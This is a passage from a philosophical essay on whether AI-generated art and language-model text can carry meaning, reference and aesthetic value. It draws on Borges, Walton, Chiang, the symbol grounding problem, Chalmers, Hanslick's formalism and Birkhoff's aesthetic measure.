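Jorge Luis Borges had invented a literary version in 1939. His character Pierre Menard, a French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write some chapters of *Don Quixote* without copying them, and his pages match those of Cervantes word for word. The narrator quotes a phrase from both versions that calls history the mother of truth. He reads it as ordinary rhetorical praise when Cervantes writes it, but when Menard, a contemporary of William James, writes it, he finds the startling idea that history produces truth instead of investigating it. He also finds Menard's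 style archaic and a little affected, while Cervantes wrote the Spanish of his day.

These examples support the same argument. Let *p*(*x*) be everything an audience can perceive in a work and *e*(*x*) what the work expresses. If two works *a* and *b* have

*p*(*a*) = *p*(*b*) but *e*(*a*) ≠ *e*(*b*)

then no rule can calculate *e* from *p* alone. It would need a further input, *h*(*x*), for the work's history. In other words, a work's aesthetic properties depend on more than its form.

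The argument is valid, so an opponent has to deny that *e*(*a*) and *e*(*b*) differ. Someone who thinks beauty depends on form could say that the canvases are equally dull and only the stories about them are interesting. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin said that Menard had just produced another copy of Cervantes's text. Borges was also at least partly joking, and readers needn't trust the judgment of his narrator, who is a snob.

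*Categories of Art* (Walton, 1970) gives an example in which the difference is easier to see as belonging to the work. The passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), describes a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but are moulded in relief, some rolling and some jagged. Its members would see Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica. Walton thinks it would strike them as cold or restful, whereas it strikes us as violent.

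He explains this by distinguishing the features that are standard for a category from those that vary within it. Flatness is standard for paintings, so viewers take it for granted and notice the figures. For guernicas the figures are standard and the flatness stands out. Walton doesn't conclude that *Guernica* is violent for us and restful for them. He thinks that some categories are correct for a work, and that the considerations in favour of a category include:

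- how many of the work's features are standard for it
- how good the work is when people see it that way
- whether the artist intended it
- whether the artist's society already recognized it

Picasso intended a painting, in a society that had paintings, so the picture really is violent.

A viewer doesn't need to know any of this history. In *Aesthetic Properties*, a later restatement, Walton says that people learn to see works in the right categories mainly by looking at other works, and that they can then simply see that a picture is serene. They can also be fooled, and his examples of what might fool them include forgeries and computer-generated music in the style of Brahms.

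In *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, Savčić (2025) applies these tests to AICAN, an image generator penalized in training for imitating established styles. She argues that its images belong to no established category and have no artist's intention behind them. An image may look serene in one category and bleak in another, but nothing makes either category correct. She would therefore call the images aesthetic objects rather than artworks. Aesthetic objects also include natural things people enjoy looking at.

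Her argument applies better to AICAN than to most image generators. If someone asks a program for a still life in the style of Cézanne, the category is well established and the person has an intention. Even AICAN's images have a history, because its makers chose the training pictures and designed the penalty. Savčić is probably right that this isn't the kind of history Walton had in mind, but audiences could come to recognize pictures like these as their own category.

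### Choices, cameras and a urinal

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang puts more weight on the individual maker. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he says that art results from making many choices. By his rough count, writing a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while writing a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. The program has to supply the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one of them, which is derivative. Chiang thinks the small choices matter as much as the large ones, and he doubts that a good thriller would stay as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with an equivalent one.

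Photography seems to be a counterexample, because a camera records thousands of leaves that the photographer never chose. Chiang replies that photographers still make a vast number of choices, and that the effect of those choices is visible when an amateur's pictures are compared with a professional's. He accepts that a person could make as many choices with an image generator. The film director Bennett Miller, for example, generated more than a hundred thousand images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at the twenty he exhibited. *From Creation to Curriculum* (2024) also compares image generation to photography, since photographers sift through hundreds of images to find one. But Chiang thinks companies want to sell programs that produce a lot of output from very little input, and he sees no equivalent of Miller's process for novelists. In a 2025 interview with Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities,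 *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, he compared the creative potential of such programs for writing to that of scanography, a minor genre of pictures made with digital scanners.

Miller's exhibition also shows how hard it is to count choices. Accepting or rejecting each image would take 100,000 decisions. But there are about 2²⁷¹ ways to pick 20 images from 100,000, so he could have specified his selection by answering about 271 yes-or-no questions. Neither figure measures how good the exhibition was.

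Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, points out that many artists have deliberately given up control. One early twentieth-century collage consists of strips of paper pasted where they fell, and Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Marcel Duchamp went further in 1917 by signing a urinal and submitting it to an exhibition as *Fountain*. *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes his view that an ordinary object could become art by "the mere choice of an artist". *AI-Generated Imagery* (2023) proposes treating generated images as an extension of this idea because they too are mass-produced. Savčić rejects the comparison because the urinal mattered partly for being plain, whereas people admire generated images for looking good.

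She is right about the difference in purpose, but one choice was still enough for Duchamp, so found objects count against Chiang's argument from the number of choices. History still matters, because choosing a urinal was provocative only in a society with art exhibitions and firm ideas about what belonged in them. Found objects also don't show that a program can be an artist on its own. Wong himself says that AI products are not "quasi-artists", and his examples defend people who use machines.

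Chiang's other argument is that language requires an intention to communicate. A dog can show that it is happy to see someone, but ChatGPT can print "I'm happy to see you" without being happy or wanting anything. A sincere apology is valuable even though people have said "I'm sorry" millions of times. Similarly, he thinks art is new because it comes from one person's life and reaches another person at a particular moment.

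Chiang conflates intending to communicate with feeling what one says. A receptionist who says "happy to see you" to a guest she can't stand is still using language. So the program's lack of happiness isn't enough to establish Chiang's conclusion, and he also has to show that the program intends nothing.

### What a program inherits

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use externalism to argue that a program's words may refer to things. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. They also imagine Luke, a logic student who reads the same sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend. His message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke knows nothing else of substance about Peano,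 and his one belief about him fits Gödel better. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of the name goes back to the man.

Now suppose that a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. The argument that its word refers to Peano runs as follows:

1. A word refers through the history of its use in a community, even if the speaker has no knowledge or experience of the thing.
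2. The words in a language model's training text have histories of this kind.
3. If the model's use of a word continues that history, the model's word refers to the same thing.

The usual objection is that the model receives only strings of symbols, which can't by themselves determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have histories, whether or not the model has access to them. They leave open whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, and so whether its use of the words continues those histories.

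Their last example is Izzy, whom they imagine living from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with others is through a screen he controls with his brainwaves, and he learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world needn't prevent reference. But Izzy clearly wants something, and a sceptic about language models can say that this is why his words refer.

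In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already used externalism to defend the idea that a program's words refer. They thought that the existing theories were too closely modelled on human beings and had to be changed first. They have since gone much further, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". The argument from inheritance doesn't require such a strong claim, since the name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano even though nobody thinks the encyclopedia is an agent.

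An encyclopedia has authors who meant what they wrote, however, and a model may produce a sentence that nobody has written before. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but argues that speakers' intentions help determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke needs at most an implicit intention to use the name as others do, which a child can have without being able to explain it. They don't settle whether a language model can have it too.

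Inheritance also has a limit that Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the novel reference problem. They argue that even a new sentence can take its meaning from the human text behind it. But suppose a cook asks a model to name her new mixture of salt and herbs, and it suggests "Brindle". Nobody has used that name for the mixture before, so inheritance can't explain how the name refers to the mixture. The model's own intentions might explain it, if it has any. A less controversial explanation is that the name refers to the mixture because the cook adopts it.

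### Having something at stake

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appealing to history can make reference look too thin, like a line from a program's output back through its training data to an object. Floridi and colleagues object more sharply that "inheritance is not possession". They say that a model learns only that people say "Paris is the capital of France", and compare the model to Poe's raven repeating "Nevermore".

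This is a weak argument against reference. Floridi and colleagues accept that a person can be connected to Paris through books and other people's testimony, and Luke had learned only what an article said about Peano. If Luke's word refers and the model's doesn't, something else must explain the difference. Their better argument comes from Brandom. When Luke's friend asks how he knows, Luke is obliged to answer, and he may be embarrassed when he learns about Gödel.

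Words can refer to things even when the speaker isn't answerable for them. An actor who says "I'll pay you on Friday" on stage uses English words with their ordinary meanings, but nobody expects to be paid. A program's words could likewise refer to Paris or to salt even if the program had no stake in its output.

Floridi and colleagues mention a case in which a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot's words had meant enough to mislead the customer, but the airline had the stake in them and was bound by the commitment.

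Floridi and colleagues think a program could never take on such a commitment, because commitments presuppose "conscious agency and mental states". This makes the view depend on experience, which it was supposed to avoid. The requirement also fits companies badly, since Air Canada isn't conscious and still owed the refund. Floridi and colleagues could answer that conscious people run the airline and can give reasons on its behalf. The law might one day allow a program to own money and forfeit it for breaking promises. Such a program would be accountable in roughly the way a company is, but accountability alone doesn't amount to significance, because losing the money might still not matter to the program.

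Philosophers also disagree about whether training can make a program part of a practice. Reto Gubelmann thinks that human feedback draws language models into practices with norms, so their words get meaning from their use. Floridi and colleagues discuss his argument and reply that a reward changes the model's weights without the model understanding it as a reason or being able to reject it. This is a fair description of training, but it is less clearly true of conversations, where a chatbot can dispute a correction and give grounds. For those cases, Floridi and colleagues have to argue that the chatbot only appears to be giving reasons.

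In art, the lack of a stake may affect the work itself. Suppose a program that had never processed any Dante produced his lines about the salt taste of another man's bread. Its words could refer to bread and salt by inheritance, but by the reasoning about Menard, it would have produced a different poem. Dante wrote the lines, which are part of Cacciaguida's prophecy, after Florence had banished him, and a reader who knows this takes them to be partly about his own life. The program's lines could be about exile, but they could not be about its own exile because it was never banished.

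Some works have no individual author's life behind them. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) cites Michel Foucault's point that epic poems handed down by recitation didn't require authors. Those poems still had a shared history, because singers altered them over generations and kept what their listeners wanted to hear again. A program's poem could acquire that kind of history if people learned it by heart and passed it on.

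## The view that relations among words carry meaning

If a program inherits the reference of its words, that reference comes from how people used the words in the past. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a program can have more meaning of its own than that, because much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and a program can learn those relations from text. Their view has to answer the symbol grounding problem, a challenge that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named and published in 1990.

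### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up the character for salt and finds a row of other characters. Looking those up leads to more characters, and eventually back to the one for salt. A learner with no other language would never find out what any of the characters mean, because the dictionary only shows which shapes go with which other shapes.

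Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad asked a narrower question than Searle did with the Chinese Room. Searle asked whether a program could understand a language, while Harnad asked how a program's symbols could mean anything without people to interpret them. Harnad thought the problem had a solution. He was thinking of programs that follow explicit rules for handling symbols. An early example was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It could obey a typed command such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, but only because its code specified which simulated feature went with "red".

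Harnad proposed connecting symbols with perception. A system would attach its symbols to stored traces of the shapes that reach its sensors and to the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. "Salt" would be attached to something like an image of white grains and to whatever distinguishes them from sugar. Defenders of the relational view think that relations among words carry more meaning than Harnad allowed.

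### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a word's meaning is the part it plays in thinking and inference. Brandom's account of commitments is a social version of it. The theory works best for a word like "and", which doesn't stand for any object. Anyone who accepts that the soup is hot and salty can conclude that it is hot and that it is salty, and anyone who accepts those two claims separately can join them. A person who reasons in these ways knows what "and" means.

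Many nouns also have a role in language but refer to nothing. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, use the example of "dragon". There are no dragons, but the English word is close to "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word for dragon is close to "serpente" and "monstro". Knowing the word therefore can't consist of having a connection with dragons.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argued that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, so a model that learns from text can capture important parts of it. Chalmers (2024) notes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference rather than a way of achieving it. If they are right, the learner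 with the dictionary doesn't need to connect its words to anything outside it to have meaning of this kind.

Floridi and colleagues accept that language models have systematic relations among their internal states. They deny that these relations amount to human meaning, because the roles concepts play in human thought depend on perception and social practice. This is a good point about "salt", whose role for a cook includes tasting the soup and reaching for the jar. It is less convincing for "and" or "seventeen", where it is hard to say what perception adds.

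Another difficulty affects people as much as machines. If the meaning of a word is its whole role in someone's thinking, two people with different beliefs about penguins may mean different things by "penguin". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns like this among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else shared theirs. A defender can reply that communication requires only similar roles, which seems right but makes sameness of meaning a matter of degree. Reference avoids the problem, since two people who disagree about penguins can still be talking about the same birds.

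### From neighbouring words to vectors

A program needs some way to find these relations in text. In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth developed what is now known as the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which a word appears are a guide to its meaning. Suppose someone goes through a small collection of texts and counts how often four words occur near "soup", "price" and "road". The invented results might be:

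| | soup | price | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| pepper | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| lorry | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| van | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that works like an arrow in space. A common way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squares. Salt has length √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9, pepper has length 7 and lorry has length 9, so

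cos(salt, pepper) = (48 + 12 + 2) / (9 × 7) = 62/63 ≈ 0.98

cos(salt, lorry) = (8 + 16 + 8) / (9 × 9) = 32/81 ≈ 0.40

With counts like these, two words have a cosine of 1 if they occur with the same neighbours in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no neighbours. Salt comes out much closer to pepper than to lorry, although the person counting needn't know what any of the words mean.

Language models start with arbitrary word vectors rather than a table of counts, and training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the weights. The models also change a word's vector to suit its context, so "salt" in a recipe and "salt" meaning an old sailor get different vectors. But as with counts, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

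The small table also shows that similarities alone don't identify what each word means. If salt trades places with lorry, and pepper with van, all six similarities among the four words stay the same. Someone who knew only those six numbers could tell that the words fall into two pairs, but not which pair names seasonings and which names vehicles.

A larger vocabulary makes such swaps harder to find, because each word then has more distinctive relations. That helps someone match words to things, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a match alone can't make a word refer. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that structures are too easy to match. Given enough pebbles on a beach, some relations among them, however contrived, will always have the same pattern as the relations among the words in a dictionary, even though the dictionary isn't about the pebbles. Putnam's stone, which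 seemed to run the traffic lights' program, raised the same problem for computation.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated Harnad's challenge in 2020 with a story about two English speakers who are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the underwater cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and uses these patterns to answer both castaways itself.

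Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually fail. If one castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would not know what to say, because it had never encountered coconuts or catapults. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and concluded that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn meaning.

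The prediction about the catapult has not held up well for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that models often give plausible answers to such questions. The octopus was also at a disadvantage because it had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model's training text includes botany textbooks and instructions for building siege engines. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore strengthen the story by supposing that the castaways never notice the change. The octopus still seems to mean nothing by its messages, but this version of the story no longer makes a testable prediction. It relies on an intuition that readers who think meaning is role may not share.

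### What assertions can teach

William Merrill and colleagues studied the question mathematically. According to Xie and Alanwar, they considered a learner who sees only the assertions in a text and has no contact with the things that expressions stand for. The learner can emulate meaning if the language has a strong form of "semantic transparency", which requires, roughly, that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs.

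In arithmetic without variables, for example, a learner who reads that 2 + 2 = 4 and 7 − 3 = 4 can group 2 + 2, 7 − 3 and 4 together and treat them as interchangeable. With enough assertions, it can tell whether any two expressions have the same value, even if it has no idea what a number is.

Variables complicate emulation because their values depend on what came before. After "let *x* = 3", the expression *x* + 1 equals 4, but after "let *x* = 9" it equals 10. Merrill and colleagues showed that when expressions can change their values like this, emulation can become uncomputable, meaning no program could get it right in every case. English has many such expressions, including "I", "here" and "the salt", which refers to different salt at different tables.

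Neither half of the result settles the dispute. The negative half concerns perfect emulation in every case, so it doesn't show that a model will often misunderstand "here". The positive half is limited because emulation preserves which expressions have the same value without determining what that value is. If every numeral stood for the corresponding negative number, 2 + 2 = 4 and 7 − 3 = 4 would still be true, since −2 + (−2) = −4 and −7 − (−3) = −4. Adding 2 × 2 = 4 would rule out this reading, because −2 × (−2) is 4, not −4. More relations leave fewer possible interpretations, as a larger vocabulary did in the case of salt and the lorry.

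### How vectors might refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations alone don't give most words their reference, but they think language models have the other things it requires. They start by separating five kinds of grounding that researchers often confuse. For the word "salt", these would be:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Salt itself |
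| Sensorimotor | Stored images, tastes and movements |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pepper" and "brine" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "salt" |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about salt |

Only referential grounding connects a word to something other than another representation. Harnad's stored images don't solve the problem, because something must still make an image of white grains an image of salt rather than sugar. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

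Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a thought experiment in which brain implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds of someone's experience. Its words would be richly connected to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

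Many philosophers who study mental representation think reference depends on two other things. An internal state must carry information about what it represents, and it must have acquired the function of doing so, as the beaver's tail slap did on Millikan's account. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so smoke without a fire isn't a mistake.

Language models get their information about the world from people's writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this meets the first condition, since most people know of enriched uranium only in this way and can still refer to it.

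Function is harder to establish because initial training selects only for predicting text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to human feedback. The model produces several answers to a question, and people rank them by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second program learns to predict the rankings, and engineers then adjust the model to give answers that this program predicts people will rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process gives the model the function of producing true statements, and that a false statement about salt is therefore a failure to represent the world and not just an improbable string.

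Graders may still reward answers that merely sound right. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's frequent errors don't matter, since an animal that runs from every rustle in the grass can still be representing predators. But running helped the animal's ancestors survive because some rustles were predators, and the grading needs a similar link to the facts.

Training might give a model as a whole the function of telling the truth, but this wouldn't show that its internal state for "salt" survived because it kept track of salt. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose a test that treats these as separate questions. They tried it on a simple agent in a grid world and on a set of word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that a particular mechanism contributed to good performance, but couldn't establish that it had persisted for that reason.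 The case for reference in language models needs evidence that the relevant mechanisms persisted because of what they contributed, at least for theories that require selection.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. If thinking requires senses, a model without senses can't think, however many relations among words it has learned.

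A precursor to the pure thinker is the floating man, imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence fully formed, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna said this man would still be sure that he existed. But the floating man could see and feel if conditions changed, so he isn't quite a pure thinker. Chalmers instead imagines an artificial system with no inputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

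Chalmers argues that if a situation seems conceivable, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason against it. One possible reason is that thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses, much as water turned out to be H₂O. Another is that all concepts might be partly sensory. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two", and he thinks the psychological evidence supports him. Putnam's arguments show that some concepts, such as water, need a connection with the environment, but not that every concept does.

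A pure thinker could have concepts of logic, number, cause and self, and could speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts. But it couldn't fully grasp redness or pain, and without contact with water or Barack Obama it could think of them only by description, as whatever fits certain conditions. Chalmers adds a second being, which can also receive and produce language but has no other senses. It could read about Obama and then think about him, inheriting the reference as Luke did with "Peano". It could also learn the word "red" from conversation, but would understand it only partially, like someone who relies on others to know what the word means.

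The argument's weak point is that it starts with someone who already thinks. It is easy to imagine a mathematician losing one sense after another and carrying on with her proofs, but Harnad asked about rows of symbols changing by rules, and it is harder to see those as thoughts about primes. Chalmers doesn't claim to have covered that case, and he says explicitly that he hasn't shown that language models think or understand. He concludes that a lack of senses isn't enough to show that they don't, and the example of arithmetic supports that conclusion well.

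### Matching shapes

Ramidi and Scharp rely on evidence rather than imagined cases. Their Representational Alignment Hypothesis is that separate systems for processing text, images, sounds and brain recordings come to arrange things in much the same way. If the text vector for "cat" is near the one for "kitten" and far from the one for "truck", the vectors for pictures of these things should be arranged similarly. Tests of this idea on colours bear on the question of whether relations fix qualities.

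Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of early word learning by Aho and colleagues. A program started with the correct word-image pairings for a small number of concepts, then had to match two new words to two new images. It chose the match in which the new words' similarities to the original words best agreed with the new images' similarities to the original images. It was right about 80 percent of the time when it started with 21 concepts and about 90 percent with 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

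Schnaus and colleagues' program matched image categories to words without any known pairs, using only the pattern of similarities within each set. On a standard collection of pictures in ten categories, it classified 51.1 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Other researchers aligned English and Italian word vectors in a similar way and produced translations as good as those from methods that start with a dictionary.

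Some of the other evidence is much weaker. A comparison of word vectors with electrical brain activity in people listening to stories found average correlations of only about 0.06 and 0.09. Ramidi and Scharp also acknowledge that the methods for making vectors may create some of the similarity. They compare this to ZIP files, which have the same format whether they contain documents, images or spreadsheets. The concern applies to the work of Aho and colleagues, who used the same kind of method for words and images.

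To explain the agreement, Ramidi and Scharp follow Anders Søgaard, who argues that words occur together because the things they refer to occur together in people's experience. Someone describing a hike, for example, is likely to mention mountains, trails and camping. Minyoung Huh and colleagues instead propose that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp take this to mean that the networks are discovering reality's fundamental structure. They reject it because the shared pattern also includes dragons, which aren't real, and the word "hot", which, as Locke's example of the two hands suggests, describes how things feel to people.

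They also use the hypothesis to respond to the octopus thought experiment. If the octopus had a camera, they argue, it could arrange its pictures by similarity, search for the best match between that arrangement and the arrangement of the castaways' words, and so work out what "coconut" refers to without having seen a coconut.

Bender and Koller could fairly reply that an octopus with a camera has more than the form of language. Ramidi and Scharp would say that the messages already contained the pattern and the camera only helped the octopus use it. Both points can be right. A street plan without names has the shape of Lisbon even before anyone compares it with the city, but it is a plan of Lisbon because a surveyor drew it from those streets. A doodle that happened to have the same shape would not be a plan of Lisbon. Ramidi and Scharp accept something like this, since they say that the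 patterns among words must have been caused in the right way. So their account of reference, like that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, needs a causal history as well as relations.

### Solving the problem or getting round it

Floridi and colleagues (December 2025) agree that the history of the text explains why language models do so well. They conclude that the models bypass the symbol grounding problem without solving it. In their diagram of how people and models arrive at claims about the world, an arrow for direct experience runs from a person's situation to the world, but the model's side has no such arrow. A person types a question, the model produces text, and a person then interprets that text as a claim about something.

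They call the model's answer sound if it contains only claims that a suitably well-informed person could have drawn from reliable content. If *h* is the questioner's situation, the condition is

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

In one example, the model answers with light, carbon dioxide and soil, and fails because soil is not among the human answers. The condition doesn't quite measure truth, because a model that repeats an error from the sources people rely on is still sound. A shopping company's help program also fails if it correctly answers a question about computer code, because nothing in the company's material supports the answer.

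The condition also doesn't explain why a model's words would lack reference. Floridi and colleagues explain this by the difference between using a sentence and quoting it. When Alice says that snow is white, she makes a claim about snow, which she can check by looking. A language model, they say, only rearranges quotations. It can't check them against snow, so nothing corrects it when the patterns in its text produce an error. If Ma and Narayanan are right that prediction doesn't need grounding, fluent writing alone is poor evidence that a model's words refer to anything.

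Defenders of the relational view can answer that the diagram's missing arrow is an unproven assumption. Someone who learned the word "uranium" from a newspaper can't check her sentences against uranium either. Floridi and colleagues could reply that she learned many other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", by handling things, and that these support the rest. A language model has no such words. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a speaker must learn some words by handling things before borrowing others. Chalmers thinks a being with no sense except language, and so with no words of this kind, could still refer to Obama.

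Giving the model a camera wouldn't satisfy Floridi and colleagues, who say that photographs are themselves representations made by people and that even a robot only processes data from its sensors. But a human retina also turns light into signals for the brain to process, so if processing signals ruled out contact with the world, people would have no contact with it either. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is experience, which a robot lacks. That may be true, but then their objection is that machines don't have experiences, and how information reaches them doesn't matter. Chalmers tentatively suggests that even a text-only model might be doing a sort of sensing when it reads an image file written out as text.

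### What success would establish

The relational view gives strong reasons to think that conceptual role doesn't require senses, at least for logic and arithmetic. Its case for reference is more conditional, because it also depends on the history of the text or the training. Conceptual role and reference are also separate achievements. Quigley and Maynard note that a system could pass a test of whether its words refer to the right objects and still fail a test of inference or social use.

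*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave understanding aside. One answer is that reference allows a program's statements to be true or false in their own right. If its word "salt" refers to salt, its statement that salt dissolves in water is true whether or not anyone reads it. If the word doesn't refer, the program has only produced a string that people can use to make a true statement. It is a further question how much a speaker can understand of words like "salty" without the matching experience, and some of the evidence comes from people who lack one of the senses.

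Even complete success would not make words matter to the program. A model might correctly infer that a patient whose doctor has forbidden salt should send back the soup, and its words might refer to the salt and the soup, but the soup can harm only the patient. Chalmers's pure thinker faces a similar limit. He quotes the philosopher Catherine Wilson, who writes that minds without bodies would feel neither pain nor pleasure. Such a mind could prove that there is no largest prime, but understanding the proof would give it no reason to care about the result.

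## The view that beauty is a matter of form

A program that cares about nothing could still write a beautiful melody if a melody's beauty lies in how its notes fit together. The view that beauty lies in such arrangements is called formalism. The Viennese critic Eduard Hanslick gave the classic defence of it for music in *Vom Musikalisch-Schönen* (*On the Musically Beautiful*, 1854), where he attacked the common opinion that music exists to express or arouse feelings.

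### Hanslick on sounding forms

Hanslick's best-known claim is that the content of music consists of sounding forms in motion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eduard Hanslick (1825–1904)* quotes a translation of the phrase as "sonically moved forms." Hanslick compares music to an arabesque (a pattern of curling ornamental lines) that keeps changing as someone watches. Such a pattern can be graceful without representing anything.

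Hanslick's main argument is that feelings involve thoughts. Hope includes the idea of a better future, and sadness the idea of a happiness now lost. The philosopher Peter Kivy illustrates this with a man who is angry because he thinks his uncle Charlie is cheating at cards. If the man learns that Charlie played the wrong card by accident, his anger will probably disappear. An instrumental piece can't convey thoughts like these, so Hanslick concludes that it can't represent hope or anger. It can only share their movement, by speeding up, slowing down, swelling or fading, and the same movement can go with very different feelings.

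Hanslick's most famous example comes from Gluck's opera about Orpheus. Audiences wept when Orpheus sang that he had lost his Eurydice, but Gluck's contemporary Boyé remarked that the tune would suit the words "I have found my Eurydice" at least as well. Hanslick agrees but partly blames Gluck, because music can express sorrow more truly than this. This concession weakens his case, because if some tunes suit sorrow better than others, music must be able to express at least something of sorrow.

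Kivy and Stephen Davies developed a version of formalism in which a melody can be sad because it moves as sad people do, slowly and with a droop. On this view, the composer doesn't have to be sad, so in principle a program could write sad music.

Hanslick also denies that the composer's feelings explain the effect of the music. He says a theme thrills people because of its "extreme intervals", not because of the composer's supposed extreme grief. The grief may have led the composer to choose those intervals, but listeners hear only the intervals. He compares the critic to a lawyer who ignores whatever isn't in his brief. Anyone persuaded by Danto's identical canvases will reply that the critic should also consider a work's history.

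Hanslick also compares music to a kaleidoscope, but adds that music comes directly from a creative mind, whereas a kaleidoscope is only a clever toy. On his account, composing requires thought even if it doesn't require grief. But he also says that the evidence of this thought must be in the music itself. By that standard, a critic who finds it there can't withdraw their praise on learning that a program wrote the piece.

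His argument is also limited to music. He says a poem has a subject that people can put into words, so his reasons for ignoring the composer's grief don't automatically justify ignoring Dante's exile.

Hanslick didn't think anyone could calculate beauty. He wrote that the dullest theme may be symmetrical, and he mocked the physicist Ørsted's admiration for circles by imagining "the horror of a completely round composition".

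### Birkhoff's formula

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff tried to calculate beauty anyway. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), he proposed that

*M* = *O*/*C*

where *M* is the aesthetic measure of an object, *O* its order and *C* its complexity. He thought that people make an effort to take in a complex object, and that the order they find in it rewards the effort.

The formula can't be used until someone decides what counts as order. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, sets out his rules for polygons, which work as follows for an upright square and for an irregular four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (5, 4) and (2, 3):

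| Term | What it measures | Square | Irregular figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | Symmetry about a vertical line | 1 | 0 |
| *E* | Balance | 1 | 1 |
| *R* | Rotational symmetry | 2 | 0 |
| *HV* | Fit with a horizontal and vertical grid | 2 | 0 |
| *F* | Unsatisfactory form | 0 | 2 |
| *O* | *V* + *E* + *R* + *HV* − *F* | 6 | −1 |
| *C* | Number of straight lines that contain the sides | 4 | 4 |
| *M* | *O*/*C* | 1.5 | −0.25 |

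The square looks the same after each of four quarter-turns, and Birkhoff halves that number, so the square gets 2 for rotation. The irregular figure is balanced, since its centre of area lies well within its base, but it loses two points because it has no symmetry and its sides run in too many unrelated directions.

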